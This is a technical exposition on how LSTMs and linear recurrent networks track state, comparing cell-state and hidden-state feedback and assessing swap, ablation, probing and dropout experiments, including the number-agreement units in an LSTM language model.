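*xLSTM* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, 2024) updates the LSTM for large language models and introduces two new cells. The sLSTM keeps the weights from the previous hidden state h to the candidate and the gates. The paper calls this feedback "memory mixing", because it lets cells influence one another. The mLSTM stores a matrix instead of a single number in each cell and drops the feedback.

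Dropping it makes training much faster. If the network knows every f and u in advance, it can merge two updates in a row into one of the same form:

$$c_2 = f_2 f_1\,c_0 + (f_2 u_1 + u_2)$$

Without feedback, a graphics processor can merge all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then pairs of pairs, processing 1,024 steps in ten rounds. With feedback, $f_2$ depends on $h_1$, so the second step must wait for the first. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) removes the previous state from the gates and candidates of GRUs and LSTMs for this reason. One of the resulting networks is the minLSTM that did well on Fan and colleagues' comparison of two tokens.

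Beck and colleagues trained small two-block networks on formal-language tasks. The table gives some of the scores, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Mamba is a linear recurrent network, and Llama is a transformer.

| Network | Feedback from h | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Even pairs | Cycle navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| sLSTM only | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
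| mLSTM only | no | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| Mamba | no | 0.13 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| Llama | no | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

Even pairs is the task of checking whether the first and last symbols of a string match. The mLSTM does this perfectly, since it only has to store one symbol and compare it with another. It fails on parity, where each input has to change the stored value in a cycle. The two cells also differ in memory size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback, but a larger memory should hardly hurt on parity, and the failure matches the algebraic prediction. A network with one block of each kind scored 1.0 on parity again.

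Cycle navigation looks like an exception. The network follows moves forwards and backwards around a small ring and reports its final position, which is also counting in a cycle. The mLSTM and Mamba probably do well because random moves mostly cancel out. A plain running total then stays small, and the network only has to learn which position goes with each of a few dozen totals.

On ordinary text, the feedback made almost no difference. Beck and colleagues trained language models of about 400 million parameters on 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Perplexity was 13.43 with only mLSTM blocks and 13.48 with one sLSTM block for every seven mLSTM blocks. For models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the figures were 8.89 and 9.00.

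### Parity without feedback

The last column of the parity table shows a network that Grazzi and colleagues describe. On a 1 it multiplies its state by −1 and adds 1, and on a 0 it leaves the state unchanged. The state therefore switches between 0 and 1 on each 1, as parity requires, and the multiplier depends only on the current input. An LSTM would need a forget gate that can go down to −1 to do this.

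Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent network with finite precision can't solve parity at every length if its multipliers are all real and never negative. If the multiplier is a matrix, the condition applies to its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or flips the state along particular directions. When they widened the allowed range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 1, networks like Mamba trained on strings of up to 40 symbols went from chance accuracy to perfect scores on parity in tests with strings of up to 256.

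The sign must also depend on the input. A network that multiplied by −1 at every step would flip on the 0s too, so it would track whether the string's length is odd. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* argues that many earlier linear networks lacked one of these two properties.

Repeatedly multiplying a value by a single real number can make it alternate between two states, but can't make it cycle through three. A rotation by a third of a turn can, though it requires two numbers that mix with each other (or one complex number). In an LSTM, values from different units mix only in the U matrices, on the feedback path. These linear networks instead mix values along the route that carries the old state forward.

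This design has reached full-size language models. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters in which three quarters of the layers are linear recurrent layers of a type called Gated DeltaNet, and the rest are attention layers, as in a transformer. Each recurrent layer multiplies its stored matrix by

$$\alpha_t\,(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$$

where the current input determines the vector k, which has length 1, and the numbers α and β, which lie between 0 and 1. Along the direction of k, this scales the stored content by α(1 − 2β). With β near 0 the layer keeps that content, with β at 0.5 it erases it, and with β near 1 it reverses its sign. The model reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as a comparable transformer after 49% fewer training tokens. The comparison doesn't show how much the negative multipliers contributed,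 but it does show that a strong language model can track state with no feedback from a hidden state into its gates.

### Feedback that corrects errors

A network that flips its state by multiplying by −1 doesn't correct its errors, though this doesn't appear in short tests. Suppose a little noise moves the state from 0 to 0.1. The next 1 in the input takes it to 0.9, and the one after that takes it back to 0.1. The error stays, and further errors add to it. The LSTM unit with feedback into its candidate nearly removes an error in one step. If its cell state slips from 1 to 0.8, the next flip gives −0.997 instead of −0.999, because the tanh flattens the difference.

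*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) proves a general version of this. Take a sequence of inputs that should return every state to itself, such as two 1s in parity. In a linear recurrent network, the sequence multiplies the state by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. If this returns each correct state exactly to itself, it must also preserve the differences between those states. An error that pushes the network from one state towards another is a difference of this kind, so the network preserves it too.

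Chung and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 60 symbols and looked for the greatest length, up to 1,000, at which accuracy stayed at 90% or more. Besides parity, the networks had to count in cycles of six and keep track of the order of three objects while the input shuffled them. The table shows one-layer networks, with the best result from a search over settings:

| Network | Does the update's multiplier or slope depend on the old state? | Parity | Cycle of six | Order of three objects |
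|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | no | not learned | not learned | not learned |
| Mamba with negative multipliers | no | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Gate reads only the input | no | 1,000 | 300 | 500 |
| Gate reads the input and the old state | yes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Simple RNN with tanh | yes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The third and fourth rows come closest to a controlled test of the feedback into a gate, because the two networks differ mainly in what the gate reads. Chung and colleagues also added noise to the state at step 20 and tracked the error. The error shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps when the gate read the old state, but grew when the gate read only the input.

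Reading the state isn't strictly necessary for long tracking, since a two-layer version of the third network reached 1,000 on the shuffled objects. Parity is a weak test of error correction because the error changes sign at each 1 but needn't grow, and the network can tolerate a lot of error when it has only two states to tell apart.

An LSTM's feedback can't correct every error. If a leaky forget gate causes a large count in the cell state c to drift, the hidden state hardly changes because it is already saturated, so the feedback doesn't reveal the drift.

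### Feedback into the candidate or into the gates

Levy and colleagues never tried the opposite of their first variant, a network in which the candidate reads the old state and the gates don't. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, built one. Its state is a matrix H, and its update is

$$Z_t = \tanh(H_{t-1}W + k_t v_t^\top)$$
$$H_t = f_t H_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) Z_t$$

The forget gate f and the vectors k and v depend only on the current input. After training to track the order of three objects in sequences of 128 steps, the network was still at least 99.5% accurate at 512 steps, and so was a GRU. A linear network that can in theory represent the task was close to perfect up to 256 steps and then got worse. So feedback into the candidate is enough for tracking states, even without feedback into the gates.

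The feedback can also be narrower than in a standard LSTM. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs in which each unit's h feeds back only to that same unit. A single layer scored 100% on parity, compared with 51% for Mamba2, a later version of Mamba. Flipping a bit therefore doesn't require units to influence one another. These LSTMs also had peepholes, so part of the feedback may have come directly from c.

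They also found a way to train such networks in parallel. The method starts from a guess for all the hidden states and corrects them together in repeated rounds, three of which were enough for their networks. So the feedback, at least in this restricted form, no longer rules out large-scale training.

How often the feedback must arrive depends on the task. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) adds feedback to a transformer by using the final state from each token to process the next. Without it, accuracy fell to chance on parity and on tracking the order of five objects. When the feedback arrived only once every four tokens, accuracy on 64-bit parity was still 99%, but accuracy on tracking the five objects fell from 100% to 20% at the same length. This is probably because a network can work out the parity of four bits without feedback and then combine it with the stored answer, whereas the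 combined effect of four swaps of the objects depends on the order of the swaps.

### Tasks beyond the reach of linear updates

With suitable matrices, a linear network can in theory follow any system with a fixed number of states. The gap widens when the number of possible states grows with the input. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the network receives a starting point, then a list of one-way links, and must determine whether the links lead to a given target. Each point has at most one outgoing link, and the links come in order. A program can solve this by storing its current position. When it reads a link from 5 to 9, it moves to 9 if it is at 5 and otherwise stays where it is, so the effect of each link depends on the stored position.

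Merrill and colleagues prove that a recurrent network with a nonlinear update can solve this task. They also prove that linear recurrent networks can't, if a standard but unproved assumption about parallel computation holds. In their experiments, every network did well on graphs of up to 100 points, the range used in training. On graphs of up to 300 points, the nonlinear network stayed nearly perfect, while the linear networks and the transformer got much worse.

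Uncertainty can also make a nonlinear update necessary. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) trained networks on records of Python sessions that repeatedly rearrange a set of values. A linear network with negative multipliers learned to track the values reliably. But if a step in the program is random, the network has to keep a probability for each possible state and, after each observation, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A fixed scaling and addition can't do this, because it requires dividing by a total that depends on the probabilities themselves.

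How much this feedback matters for ordinary language is less clear. Danieli and colleagues' LSTM solved parity where Mamba2 could not, but when both models had about 7 billion parameters and the same training text, Mamba2 had the better perplexity, 8.62 against 9.16. Mishra and colleagues attribute such results to the small states of older recurrent networks. When they gave a nonlinear network a matrix state and combined it with attention layers, its perplexity was 0.4 to 0.5 points better than that of a similar model with Gated DeltaNet layers, and replacing a single recurrent layer brought comparable gains in accuracy. This is some evidence that feedback helps with text, though the two kinds of layer also differ in other ways.

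### Does the feedback make h the computing part?

A network can do without the feedback if each input should affect the memory in the same way whatever the memory holds. This is true of storing a cue, replacing it and keeping a running total. Judging by Levy and colleagues' results, it is also true of most of what their language tasks required. An LSTM needs the feedback when the right response to an input depends on the stored value in a way that more layers can't reproduce, as in parity or following links.

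Even then, it would be misleading to call h the computing part. In the parity unit, h is only a squashed copy of c. The feedback weight of −5 and the candidate's tanh reverse the stored value, and the result goes into c. A GRU or a simple RNN does the same with one vector, so the task requires feedback but not a second state. With a negative multiplier, the stored value reverses without h.

The parity unit also has to output its stored value at every step. When the input is 1, the candidate depends on h from the step before. The output gate for that earlier step is set before the next input arrives, so it has to stay open all the time in case the next input is a 1. A probe would therefore find the bit in both c and h at every step, which is not what the strong form predicts for a stored value.

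This affects how we should interpret an ablation of h. If a researcher sets h to zero just before the parity unit reads a 0, the unit keeps its bit, because the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0. If the researcher does so just before the unit reads a 1, the candidate is tanh(0) = 0, and the unit overwrites the bit with 0. Imposing the gate values from an undisturbed run would not save the bit, because those gates also replace it with the candidate. The researcher might then conclude that only h had stored the bit, although c held it until the flip.

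## Experiments that can tell which state carries the information

The ablation of the parity unit shows that an experiment on one state can suggest that the wrong state carries the information, even in a single unit. We can find out what each kind of experiment can establish by trying it on units so small that we already know the answer.

### What crosses from one step to the next

The LSTM update looks like this when we write out what the gates and the candidate depend on:

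$$c_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1}) \odot c_{t-1} + i(x_t, h_{t-1}) \odot \tilde{c}(x_t, h_{t-1})$$
$$h_t = o(x_t, h_{t-1}) \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

In the LSTM's update equations, the old cell state appears once, on the cell path, and the old hidden state appears four times, on the feedback path. Nothing else from earlier steps appears, so anything a layer remembers must pass from one step to the next in c, in h, or in the two together. In a stack, each layer has its own c and h, so a bit that is missing from one layer may be carried in another.

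Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *h-detach*, split the derivatives of the LSTM along the same two paths. For one unit with feedback weights u, a small change in the old states changes the new cell state by

$$\delta c_t = f_t\,\delta c_{t-1} + \psi_t\,\delta h_{t-1}$$
$$\psi_t = f_t(1-f_t)\,c_{t-1}u_f + i_t(1-i_t)\,\tilde{c}_t u_i + i_t(1-\tilde{c}_t^2)\,u_c$$

The factor f belongs to the cell path and ψ to the feedback path. A change can switch between c and h at every boundary, so the product of these factors over many steps expands into many terms, one for each route. Ten steps give 1,024 routes, only one of which stays on the cell path throughout.

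### Two units that remember the same bit

Both of the following units have to remember a plus or a minus while nothing relevant arrives.

- The *holding unit* has f = 1, i = 0 and o = 1. Its cell state stays at 1 or −1.
- The *rewriting unit* has f = 0, i = 1, o = 1 and a candidate of tanh(5h). It discards its cell state at every step and computes a new one from h.

If the rewriting unit's h is 0.76, the candidate is tanh(3.8) ≈ 0.999. That becomes the new c, and the new h is tanh(0.999) ≈ 0.76 again. If h is −0.76, all the signs reverse. So both units have a cell state of about ±1 and a hidden state of about ±0.76 at every step, and a probe can decode the bit perfectly from either state of either unit. Probing cannot distinguish the two units, because they differ only in which state's copy of the bit the next step uses.

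The holding and rewriting units differ in how they respond to errors. If the holding unit's c slips from 1 to 0.9, it stays at 0.9. In the rewriting unit, a small error in h shrinks to about 0.4% of its size in one step. *LSTM-UT* (Kavuncu and Hafez, 2026) recounts a 1994 result by Bengio and colleagues that applies here. A network stores a state robustly when its dynamics pull it towards one of several stable values, but the gradient to earlier steps then vanishes. A researcher who judged importance by gradients would therefore conclude that the rewriting unit's h hardly matters, even though only h carries the bit.

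### Swapping one state

The swap test uses two runs of the same network, one that has stored a plus and one that has stored a minus. At a step boundary, after the network has computed h but before the next input arrives, the researcher copies one state from the minus run (the donor) into the plus run and lets it continue. The table shows what happens to the bit, along with the results of setting a state to zero at the same moment:

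| Change to the plus run | Holding unit | Rewriting unit |
|---|---|---|
| Take c from the minus run | Turns to minus | Stays plus |
| Take h from the minus run | Stays plus | Turns to minus |
| Take both | Turns to minus | Turns to minus |
| Set c to zero | Bit lost | Stays plus |
| Set h to zero | Stays plus | Bit lost |

Swapping only c or only h distinguishes the two units. Swapping both can't, because together they are the layer's whole state, so the run has to continue as the donor run would have. The double swap is still a useful check that the code works and that the bit isn't being carried forward by another layer.

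The result depends on when the researcher edits c. Suppose the researcher changes the rewriting unit's c from 0.999 to −0.999 before the network computes h. The new h is then −0.76, the next candidate is about −1, and the unit switches to minus, just as the holding unit would. Because this edit changes both states, the researcher has to leave h at the value it had before the edit to test c alone.

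Trained units may well fall between these two extremes, where a swap at one boundary identifies the larger contribution but can hide the smaller one. Take f = 0.6, i = 0.4 and the same candidate, tanh(5h), so that the unit keeps 60% of its old value and rewrites the rest. Swapping c gives −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, and the unit settles at minus. Swapping h gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the unit recovers to plus. Judging by these swaps alone, c would seem to carry the bit and h to have no part in it. But if the researcher holds h at the minus value for a second step, c falls to about −0.28 and the bit flips.

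Zeroing is even less informative here. The unit recovers when either state is zeroed, restarting from 0.4 if it is c and from 0.6 if it is h. A researcher who tried only these two ablations might therefore conclude that neither state held the bit. Only zeroing both together shows that each was a backup for the other.

### Scoring a swap

Swapping in a donor's state can change a network's output because it transfers information or because it damages the network. Researchers can tell these apart by checking whether the output changes to the donor's answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) did this with a different kind of model, which reasons in a series of vectors before it answers. The paper paired prompts that had the same last input but a different intermediate result, then swapped the model's state at one position. At the second reasoning vector, 91.0% of answers changed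 and 71.5% became the donor's answer, so about a fifth of the swaps produced some other answer. At the fifth vector, only 0.5% became the donor's answer. This check is impossible when the memory holds a single bit, because every wrong answer is also the donor's answer. Tests of c and h should therefore use a memory with three or more possible values.

The result of a swap also depends on which behaviour the researcher measures. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) swapped the whole state at one layer of Qwen3.5-4B, a small transformer, just before the model mentioned a candidate answer. The next mention matched the donor's candidate in 70% of 397 swaps, but the model's eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The paper adds that the effect on the next mention is close to expected, because the state at that point must contain whatever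 the later layers need to produce the next token.

The same applies to an LSTM's h just before an output. If swapping h changes the next word, that shows only that the output layer reads h, which we already know from the equations. To get evidence about memory, the researcher should make the swap during the wait and measure the answer several steps later.

An advantage of swapping over zeroing is that each state is a value the network really produces, although it may never produce the two values together. In the rewriting unit, for example, c and h always have the same sign, but a single swap gives them opposite signs. In a large network, such a mismatch could disturb the gates in ways unrelated to the bit.

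### What a probe can establish

*diagNNose* (Jumelet, 2020), a software library for analysing network activations, includes a partial safeguard for probes called a control task. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels. If it learns those nearly as well as the real property, its accuracy reflects the probe's capacity more than the network. Passing this check makes it more credible that the information is there, but both of our units would pass it in both states.

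Kavuncu and Hafez give an example of information that a model stores but doesn't use. They trained models to compute successive rows of a cellular automaton, a grid that changes by a fixed rule, and then to recall an earlier row. One of the models, CoTFormer, is a transformer that applies the same block repeatedly and caches the results of every repeat. At a horizon of 6 steps, replacing the cached copy of the requested row with values from another input reduced two of three trained models to chance. At a horizon of 12, the copy was still in the cache, but none of the successfully trained models depended on it.

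Kavuncu and Hafez also built a model with an LSTM-style cell beside its main stream of activations. When they swapped the cell between two inputs, the recalled rows matched the donor input only for rows of certain ages. The cell runs over repeated passes through a block, and the stream beside it isn't an ordinary hidden state, so the result doesn't show how LSTMs divide storing from computing. But it suggests that the outcome of a swap test can depend on how long ago the network stored the information. For an LSTM, it would be worth repeating the swap at several points between storage and recall.

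### Zeros, averages and resets

Zeroing a state removes its information, but it also gives the network state values it may never have encountered. Jumelet notes that LSTM language models perform better when they start from the states left by a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker than from zeros. Part of the drop in performance after zeroing a state may therefore come from the unfamiliar values rather than the lost information.

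The rewriting unit also shows that activations can recover after an ablation even when the memory has not. If h is exactly 0, it stays at 0. But if a little noise moves h to 0.01, it grows to 0.05, 0.24, 0.68 and then 0.76. Four steps after the ablation, the unit looks normal, but the bit it holds depends only on the noise.

One alternative is to replace a state with its average over many runs, but averages can be unrepresentative too. If plus and minus are equally common, the average of both states in our units is 0, a value neither unit ever reaches while it holds a bit. Suppose instead that 80% of runs store a plus. The holding unit's average c is then 0.6, so after the ablation it always outputs plus and is right 80% of the time. Accuracy drops by only 20 points even though the ablation has erased the bit completely. A test set with equal numbers of each would make the loss obvious, because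 accuracy would fall to 50%.

Resetting one state at a natural boundary, such as the end of a sentence, tests whether that state carries information across the boundary. It is better to reset it to the value the same network reaches after neutral input than to zero. The researcher should also reset both states together. If that doesn't hurt performance, the task didn't need the earlier information, and a harmless reset of the cell state or hidden state alone is weak evidence about which one carries information.

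### Removing h without removing the output

If a researcher sets h to zero at every step, the holding unit keeps its bit, but the output layer receives only zeros, so the network fails as badly as if it had forgotten the bit. *Cell-aware Stacked LSTMs for Modeling Sentences* (2018) gives the equations for a stacked LSTM, in which the h of one layer takes the place of the input in the next layer's gates. Setting h to zero in every layer therefore also deprives the upper layers of their input.

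We can fix this by changing only the copy of h that goes into the same layer's U matrices at the next step, while the output layer and the layer above still receive the original. The holding unit then produces the correct output, and the rewriting unit fails because it has lost the bit.

The researcher can also swap the four copies one at a time. If swapping only the candidate's copy produces the donor's answer, h was supplying content. If swapping the gates' copies makes the network lose the value without adopting the donor's, h was probably controlling what c keeps. This isn't a strict rule, because gates can also transmit content, as when one of the parity units described earlier passes its bit through the input gate.

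### Adding a vector

Instead of replacing a state, a researcher can add a vector to it, usually the difference between its average in plus runs and its average in minus runs. The effect depends on the size of the addition and on the unit. When the holding unit stores a minus, adding 0.3 to its c moves c from −1 to −0.7, where it stays. Adding 0.3 to the rewriting unit's h moves h from −0.76 to −0.46, but one step later h is back at about −0.75. A small addition can therefore fade almost entirely even when it is made to the state that carries the bit.

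A push of 0.8 moves the rewriting unit's h just past zero, to 0.04, and within three steps h settles at its positive value. So if a small addition to h has no effect, the researcher needs to try larger ones before concluding that h carries no information. Very large additions can push h outside the range from −1 to 1, which it can't normally leave. Setting h to 3, for example, would test how the network reacts to a value that never occurs in normal operation.

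Adding to a state does have an advantage when the stored value is a quantity, because we can predict exactly how far the later behaviour should shift. The test proposed earlier, adding 1 to a counting unit's c, is an example.

### Dropping activations during training

Several LSTM training methods disturb one path more than the other. Engineers designed them to improve performance, but the results also provide evidence about what each path does.

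Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, which discourages a network from relying too heavily on any one of them. At test time it keeps all the activations and scales them down to match the training average. *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss* (Semeniuta, Severyn and Barth, 2016) compared three places to apply dropout in an LSTM. Moon and colleagues had applied it to the cell state, and Gal had applied it to the previous hidden state used to compute the gates and the candidate. Semeniuta and colleagues applied it only to the candidate.

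If every gate is 1 and p is the share of activations kept, scaling the cell state at each step gives

$$c_t = p^{\,t}c_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{t} p^{\,t-j+1}\,\tilde{c}_j$$

With p = 0.5, a candidate from 20 steps ago has shrunk to less than a millionth of its original size. If the scaling applies only to the candidate, every term has the same factor p, however old it is.

Semeniuta and colleagues tested this on a task in which two informative symbols, each an A or a B, appear among fillers, and the network must report both in order. There are four possible answers, so chance is 25%. They also trained single-layer networks with 256 cells to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, with and without ordinary dropout on the input and output connections. In the table, the network draws new activations to drop at every step, at a rate of 0.5 for the order task and 0.25 for the text:

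| What the method drops | Order task, 15 symbols | Order task, 30 symbols | Perplexity | Perplexity with ordinary dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not reported | not reported | 125.2 | 89.5 |
| Cell state | 100% | 25% | 108.7 | 105.8 |
| Old h, into gates and candidate | 100% | 100% | 114.2 | 88.4 |
| Candidate | 100% | 100% | 100.0 | 87.0 |

Disturbing the old h did no harm on the order task, while disturbing c made the longer version unlearnable. This fits the weak form of the claim, since an unreliable cell path does more harm to old information. But the comparison is uneven because the network computes h from the damaged c. Dropping cell values therefore disturbs both paths, whereas dropping h on its way into the gates leaves c and the output alone.

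The success on 15 symbols is more surprising. The first informative symbol comes in the first five positions, so a cell that records it has to survive at least 11 rounds of dropping. The chance of that is 1 in 2,048. In about seven of every eight sequences, none of the 256 cells would survive. The networks still reached 100%, though they needed 10 to 20 times as many training iterations. They had probably learned to copy the information through h into other cells before it disappeared, much as the rewriting unit does. So training can find a solution that relies on the feedback path for storage when individual cells are unlikely to keep the information.

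When the network instead dropped the same cells throughout a sequence, it scored 100% in training even with 30 symbols, but no better than chance at test time. During training, the surviving cells kept their values, but at test time the network halved every cell's value at every step. The failure comes from this scaling, so we can learn little from it about the cell state c.

### Zoneout

*Zoneout* (Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, 2016) replaces the zeros of dropout with old values. At each time step during training, randomly chosen entries of c and h keep their values from the previous step, with separate rates for the two states. The method computes the new h from the c that the network would have had without the freezing, so freezing an entry of c doesn't change h in the same step. This avoids the confound in the cell dropout.

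For character prediction on the Penn Treebank with 1,000 units, the best rates were 0.5 for c and 0.05 for h, which reduced the test error from 1.356 to 1.252 bits per character. For word prediction with two layers of 1,500 units, Krueger and colleagues used 0.25 and 0.025, and perplexity fell from 78.4 to 77.4. In both cases, the rate for c was ten times the rate for h. GRUs and simple RNNs, which have only one state, also did best with low rates.

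Krueger and colleagues suggest that c tolerates more freezing than h because a forget gate near 1 already has a similar effect. This is plausible and fits the idea that c changes slowly while h has to be up to date. However, a frozen cell also misses any update due at that step. A counting unit that misses half its updates at random would reach about 50 after 100 additions, give or take 5. Training with this much noise probably makes the network less likely to learn exact counting, so the slow change in c may be partly a result of the high freezing rate and not only the reason c tolerates it.

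The gain in performance came from the randomness, so it isn't evidence of better storage either. In a further test, Krueger and colleagues chose the frozen entries once, at the start of training, and used the same ones for every example. The network still carried many values forward unchanged, but it did worse than an ordinary LSTM on both training and validation data.

### Blocking the gradient through h

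*h-detach* changes how the LSTM learns but leaves its computation unchanged. At each step, with some probability, it blocks the gradient from passing back through the previous h. Kanuparthi and colleagues argue that large weights on this feedback path can make its gradient overwhelm the gradient along the cell path. On average, their method scales down the feedback gradient and leaves the cell gradient unchanged.

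Their main test is a copying task. The network reads ten symbols, each one of eight kinds, waits and then has to reproduce them in order. With a delay of 300 steps, the best ordinary LSTM reached about 82% accuracy and many runs did much worse, while LSTMs trained with h-detach reached about 100%. Kanuparthi and colleagues then trained networks with a delay of 100 and tested them with longer ones:

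| Delay in the test | Ordinary training | Gradient through h blocked half the time | Blocked a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 64.9% | 74.8% | 90.7% |
| 500 | 43.0% | 52.4% | 74.7% |
| 1,000 | 28.8% | 43.5% | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 14.6% | 24.6% | 42.4% |

Guessing among eight symbols would give 12.5%, so the ordinary LSTM had lost nearly all the information at the longest delay. The method also helped on other tasks, raising accuracy from 91.1% to 92.3% on images of digits that the network read one pixel at a time in scrambled order. It did not help with language modelling.

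As a control, Kanuparthi and colleagues blocked the gradient through c instead. On the copying task with a delay of 100, these networks hadn't learned after 500 passes through the training data, whereas most ordinary LSTMs needed about 150. On digit images in normal pixel order, none reached 60% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for ordinary training. The asymmetry is good evidence that LSTMs learn long dependencies mainly from error signals on the cell path.

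It is much weaker evidence about where a trained network keeps the symbols. Blocking a gradient doesn't block the state, so h still feeds the gates and the candidate in full during training and testing. Success at long delays doesn't show where the symbols are kept either, because a rewriting unit corrects its own errors and could hold a bit for 5,000 steps as easily as for 100. Such a unit would be hard to learn from distant errors because little of a small change in h survives each step, but a network could learn it from short gaps and then use it over long ones. To find out where these networks keep the symbols, a researcher would need to swap c and h separately between runs on different sequences during the delay, and see which run's symbols the network reproduces.

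## Grammatical number in LSTM language models

In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb is plural because "boys" is plural, even though the nearest noun, "car", is singular. A language model that reads word by word has to keep one bit, singular or plural, from "boys" until it predicts the verb, and "car" must not overwrite it. The task resembles the corridor with a sign at the entrance, except that the network learned agreement only as a by-product of predicting the next word.

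Several groups have analyzed the same network, so we can combine their findings. Kristina Gulordava and colleagues trained it on Wikipedia text and released it in 2018. It has two LSTM layers of 650 units each and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Most language models are now transformers, which have no cell state, so these results don't carry over to today's chatbots.

### Two units that carry the number

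In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) generated test sentences from templates, 600 for each combination of singular and plural. They gave the network each sentence up to the verb and counted a success if it assigned the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then repeated the test for each of the 1,300 units, with that unit ablated by fixing its activation at zero.

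Two units in the upper layer, numbers 776 and 988, stood out. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a dash where it fell by less than 10%:

| Words before the verb | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
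| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |

Ablating unit 776 hurt performance only for plural subjects, and ablating unit 988 only for singular ones, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. In short sentences such as "the boy greets", no single ablation hurt performance much.

The neat split between the two units may partly result from the method of setting units to zero. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, found that both units influence the verb whatever the subject's number, and suggest that zero may not be a neutral value. This makes sense if the singular unit stays near zero after a plural subject, because setting it to zero then changes almost nothing, even though the near-zero value already signals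 to the output layer that the subject is probably not singular.

We also can't tell from these ablations whether c or h mattered. If we zero either state of a unit at every step, before the network computes its output, the output layer receives nothing from that unit. The ablation would therefore disable both the holding unit and the rewriting unit from the previous section.

### Write, protect, hold and release

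The gates are more informative, because a unit that holds its value in c needs different gate settings from one that rewrites it through h. Lakretz and colleagues first worked out how a singular unit could solve the task, then compared this scheme with the recorded gates. For "the boy near the cars greets", the scheme is:

| Word read | Forget gate | Input gate | Output gate | What happens to c |
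|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | not specified | The unit clears its old value and writes "singular" |
| near | 1 | 0 | not specified | It holds the value |
| the | 1 | 0 | not specified | It holds the value |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 1 | It holds the value and releases it for the verb |

The output gate has to open at "cars" because the network predicts the verb after reading that word. If the subject is plural, the singular unit's input gate stays closed at the subject and the plural unit stores the number instead.

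The recorded averages followed this scheme closely for both units. When the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0, almost nothing from the candidate can enter c, so the number has to survive along the cell path. A unit that rewrote the number would show the opposite settings. The averages are good evidence that the two units hold the number in c, which the ablation alone could not have provided.

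The input gate departs from the scheme by staying partly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number. It may also explain why the singular unit's c is below −1 just before the verb. A candidate can't go below −1, so a single write couldn't bring c below −1 if the unit had completely cleared its old value. Either some of the old value survived or, more likely, the unit added to its value at the next word. By the strict definition, that addition would be a small amount of computing in c, in a unit that otherwise does little but store.

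Both units use negative values to represent the number they store. If c is −1.5 and the output gate is fully open, h is about −0.91. In the output layer, the singular unit has negative weights to singular verb forms and positive weights to plural ones, so a negative h raises the scores of "greets" and other singular forms and lowers the scores of plural forms.

The scheme doesn't specify whether the output gate is closed before the last word, but the weights between the two number units suggest that it isn't. Each unit has positive weights to the other's input and forget gates, so while one has a negative h, it pushes the other's gates towards 0 and keeps that unit empty. Lakretz and colleagues describe this as mutual inhibition throughout the wait for the verb. The inhibition acts through h, so it can work only if the output gate lets out some of the stored value before the verb.

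### A unit that tells the others when to hold

To find what keeps the number units' gates in the right position between the subject and the verb, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to predict from the hidden state how many phrases were still open at each word. They then examined the units with the largest weights in that model. One of these, unit 1150, has a cell state that rises from the subject to the verb, even when another noun and verb come in between, and drops sharply afterwards.

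Unit 1150 also has unusually strong connections to the two number units. Its weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which makes the number units keep their stored values. After the verb, its activity turns negative and the effect reverses, so the number units can store the number of a new subject.

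If this account is right, one unit's c stores the number and the h of another, unit 1150, protects it. Cutting h could then destroy a stored value that h never contained. Unit 1150 must also keep its output gate open throughout the wait, because the number units' gates receive its h and not its c. Its c keeps rising, so it isn't storing a fixed value.

The evidence for this control is less direct than for the number units. Ablating all the syntax units together reduced accuracy in sentences with an intervening noun, but unit 1150's role is inferred from its activity and weights. A more direct test would block unit 1150's hidden state only where it feeds into the number units' gates, then check whether their cell states lose the number.

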